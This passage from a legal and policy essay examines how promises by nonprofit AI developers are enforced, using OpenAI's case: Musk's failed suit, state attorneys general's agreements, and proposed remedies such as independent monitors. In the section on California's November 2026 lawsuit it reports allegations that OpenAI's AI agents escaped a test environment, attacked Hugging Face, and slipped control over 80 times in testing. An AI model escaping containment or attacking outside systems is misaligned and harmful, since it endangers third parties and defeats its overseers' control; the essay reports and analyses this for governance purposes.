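| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI, and makes his last payment towards its rent |
| **August 2021** | **Cut-off for a claim that he brings in August 2024** |
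| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent only in 2023. His argument had some basis. When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. It also let investors collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received its share of the profits. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either fact. But Musk had known for years that a for-profit company existed, and his comment about Microsoft made it hard to argue that he had noticed nothing.

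On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form asked about the deadline first and told them to skip the remaining questions if he had missed it, so they never considered the merits (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, because a judge decides claims of this kind, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. She cited "a substantial amount of evidence" and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed because it was brought too late.

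**No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI broke one.** Musk called the verdict against him a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive because, in his view, Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), describes the verdict as a statement about timing, not purpose. That is the better reading, but Savitt has a point about delay, because investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI after 2019 and undoing the structure five years later would have been very disruptive.

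The deadline for suing is a particular problem when a nonprofit changes in small steps. Suppose Oakmere sets up a trading company in 2030, moves its models there in 2032 and gives one customer an exclusive licence in 2035. A donor who sues in 2030 will face the argument that Oakmere has lost nothing yet, while one who waits until 2035 may face the argument that the period for suing began in 2030. Founders could reduce this problem by promising to tell major donors about each important change, and by agreeing in the gift contract that each change starts a new period for suing.

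### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to avoid leaving "a precedent to loot charities", according to The American Bazaar. He normally cannot appeal until the trial court has resolved the whole case, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending there. So on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the part he had lost. By August she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal, according to *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese law firm's account of the case on Mondaq. She had meanwhile appointed a mediator to try to settle the rest of the case.

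In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. His companies are also due to go to trial against OpenAI in Texas in March 2027, but that case is about competition between chatbots.

An appeal might not settle the larger question either. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Gonzalez Rogers has pointed out that the jury decided a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to reopen those. The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case.

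### The attorneys general's agreements as enforcement tools

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and worked with Bonta throughout. A year later, each agreed not to oppose it in return for a similar set of promises, including that the Foundation would have the right to appoint the company's directors. Not For Private Gain counts 20 conditions. Delaware put its conditions in a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit.

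California's memorandum gives its attorney general a way to see trouble coming. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a significant reduction in its own special rights over the company;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

Three weeks is very little time to examine such a deal, given that Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year. The 21 days begin only once the attorney general has all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot use up the time by sending an incomplete notice. The attorney general may hire experts to review the change, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. This partly solves the problem of resources, but only for those four kinds of change. The state would still have to pay for experts to find out why a safety test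 went wrong, for example.

Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and progress towards the mission. Neither side has to publish what they discuss, so outsiders cannot tell how rigorous the meetings are.

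The memorandum is much weaker after a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum states no penalty. If OpenAI's annual report on the mission were eight months late, the attorney general could ask the court to order publication. OpenAI would probably publish before the hearing, having lost only some goodwill. The attorney general might also have to sue the nonprofit Foundation over the company's failure, because the Foundation is the other party to the memorandum.

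OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general has one advantage over a clause in a nonprofit's articles. It ends only if both sides agree in writing, so no future OpenAI board can cancel it alone, even by a unanimous vote. A future attorney general could still release OpenAI from it or choose not to enforce it.

Bonta also kept the more serious threat of reopening the question of whether the restructuring was lawful. He relied on what OpenAI had told him when he agreed not to object, made his agreement conditional on OpenAI having left out nothing material, and reserved all his other rights. Even if OpenAI had concealed something material, he might hesitate to reopen the question, especially after a stock market listing, when undoing the deal would hurt thousands of innocent investors.

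Whether the two attorneys general gained or lost power overall is debatable. Their authority under charity law now covers less of the business, because the nonprofit has given up managing it. But Not For Private Gain argues that they may supervise OpenAI more actively in practice, since they have regular meetings and can check specific promises. A missed deadline is also much easier to prove than a breach of a director's duty.

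### The first year

In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It was harsher about safety, noting that OpenAI had dropped references to safety from its mission statement and had dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years.

These are fair reasons to worry about OpenAI, but neither is clearly a breach. California's memorandum protects the mission as it stands in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere may not breach it. The memorandum also doesn't prevent the company from reorganising its staff. *OpenAI Report Card* also reads the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff its Safety and Security Committee properly, but the text only obliges the company to supply whatever the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation's directors never ask for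 safety researchers, the company can comply without providing any.

Some of the most ambitious promises are also hard to enforce. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, commits it to stop competing with and start helping another developer that takes safety seriously and is close to building artificial general intelligence. Both attorneys general required the company to adopt the charter, and a Delaware official called this a key concession. But the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

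The group had suggested other signs of good faith to look for in the first year, including an independent chief executive for the nonprofit and full-time staff for the safety committee. It also wanted the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons whenever it decided whether to release a model. These records would be useful in court because, without them, a board can come up with a respectable reason afterwards.

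OpenAI says it takes these problems seriously. It says that since its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a process for identifying models that do not follow instructions. It has also urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. These are real steps, but most are voluntary, so OpenAI could abandon them without breaking its agreement with either state.

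### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, after OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

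Bonta made two claims against OpenAI, neither under charity law, and he could have made both against a developer that had never been a nonprofit. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a large number of people.

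OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta probably chose the Unfair Competition Law over charity law largely because the claim is easier to prove. Under charity law, he might have had to show that the Foundation's directors broke their duties, for instance by letting dangerous tests continue for commercial reasons. That would require evidence of what a few people knew and why they acted. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, without having to prove what its directors were thinking.

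The remedies are also more useful to Bonta. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the profits OpenAI made from any misconduct, and court orders to change its practices. The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If each of a million misled customers were one violation, they would owe $5 billion. Half of either sum would come from the Foundation, whose money is supposed to go to charity.

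The lawsuit also suggests that the memorandum did not get Bonta the information he wanted. It entitled him to regular meetings and timely information, but he still needed subpoenas, and he alleges that OpenAI answered them with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. The two may simply disagree about how much a company under investigation must hand over, but a memorandum that specified which documents OpenAI must provide would have left less room for dispute.

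In California's first serious safety case against OpenAI, Attorney General Bonta chose laws that apply to any business. But he reserved his rights under charity law and could still use them. He also named the Foundation as a defendant, so he evidently sees it as more than a distant shareholder.

### Wider standing

One way to strengthen enforcement is to let more people sue. Oakmere could give a university or a research charity a contractual right to enforce its distribution bar, and lawmakers could give the same right to large donors or former directors.

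Musk's case is an argument both for and against this. He could afford a three-week trial, and his lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes, Microsoft's messages about board candidates and a list of Altman's investments. The public would probably have seen none of this otherwise, so the lawsuit was useful even though it failed. But Musk also owned a competitor, and OpenAI called the case an attempt at sabotage. A rival might well sue a nonprofit to slow it down. California's supreme court had a similar worry in 1964, when it tried to protect charities from harassment by the general public.

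Lawmakers could limit nuisance suits by requiring private claimants to get the attorney general's permission first, and by sending any money they win to charity. Musk was already asking for any money he won to go to charity. The permission requirement would screen out most nuisance suits, although an attorney general who had approved a restructuring might be reluctant to let somebody else challenge it.

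### Independent monitors

A monitor could watch a nonprofit continuously, so the attorney general would not have to wait for a scandal to issue subpoenas. The attorney general would choose the monitor and the nonprofit would pay, but neither the nonprofit nor its company could dismiss the monitor. For OpenAI, a monitor might attend the safety committee's meetings and report any incident in which the company lost control of a model.

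Ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or about 0.003% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion in assets. The same expense would strain the budgets of Ai2 or LawZero, so a smaller nonprofit might share a monitor with others or pay for an annual inspection instead.

A monitor can be captured too. Somebody who spends every day at a company may come to share its outlook, or hope to work there later. Fixed terms would help, as would a ban on working for the company for a few years afterward. Monitors also need a clear duty to report problems to the attorney general, since otherwise they may spend too long trying to solve them quietly.

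### Automatic transfer of assets

A nonprofit could also agree in advance to lose something if it breaks a promise. The UCLA professorship worked roughly like this. If UCLA did not meet the donor's conditions, the money would go to another medical school at the University of California. The donor could not get the money back, so it had no financial reason to invent a breach.

Suppose a donor gives Oakmere £50 million on similar terms, with a university as the next recipient. The contract has to define a breach precisely, because a vague term like "abandoning the mission" would lead to years of litigation, while "failing to publish safety results within 12 months" is easy to check. Somebody still has to decide whether a breach has occurred, so the transfer is not fully automatic, and the university has an incentive to find a breach. An independent arbitrator could decide more quickly than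 a court.

An AI developer is harder to transfer than money. If Oakmere had to hand over its models, the university might lack the computers to run them and the staff to keep them secure, and the researchers could refuse to move. Lenders might also charge Oakmere more if they knew it could lose its main assets by missing a deadline. A penalty this drastic may deter the enforcer more than the directors, because the enforcer would not want to destroy a useful laboratory over a late report.

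Transferring control would do less damage, because the staff, models and investors would stay where they were. Oakmere appoints its trading company's board through a special share. It could sign a contract that passes this share to an independent charity if, for example, Oakmere spends six months with fewer than four directors who have no connection with the company. As with the dataset licence, Oakmere's members could not cancel this contract by themselves.
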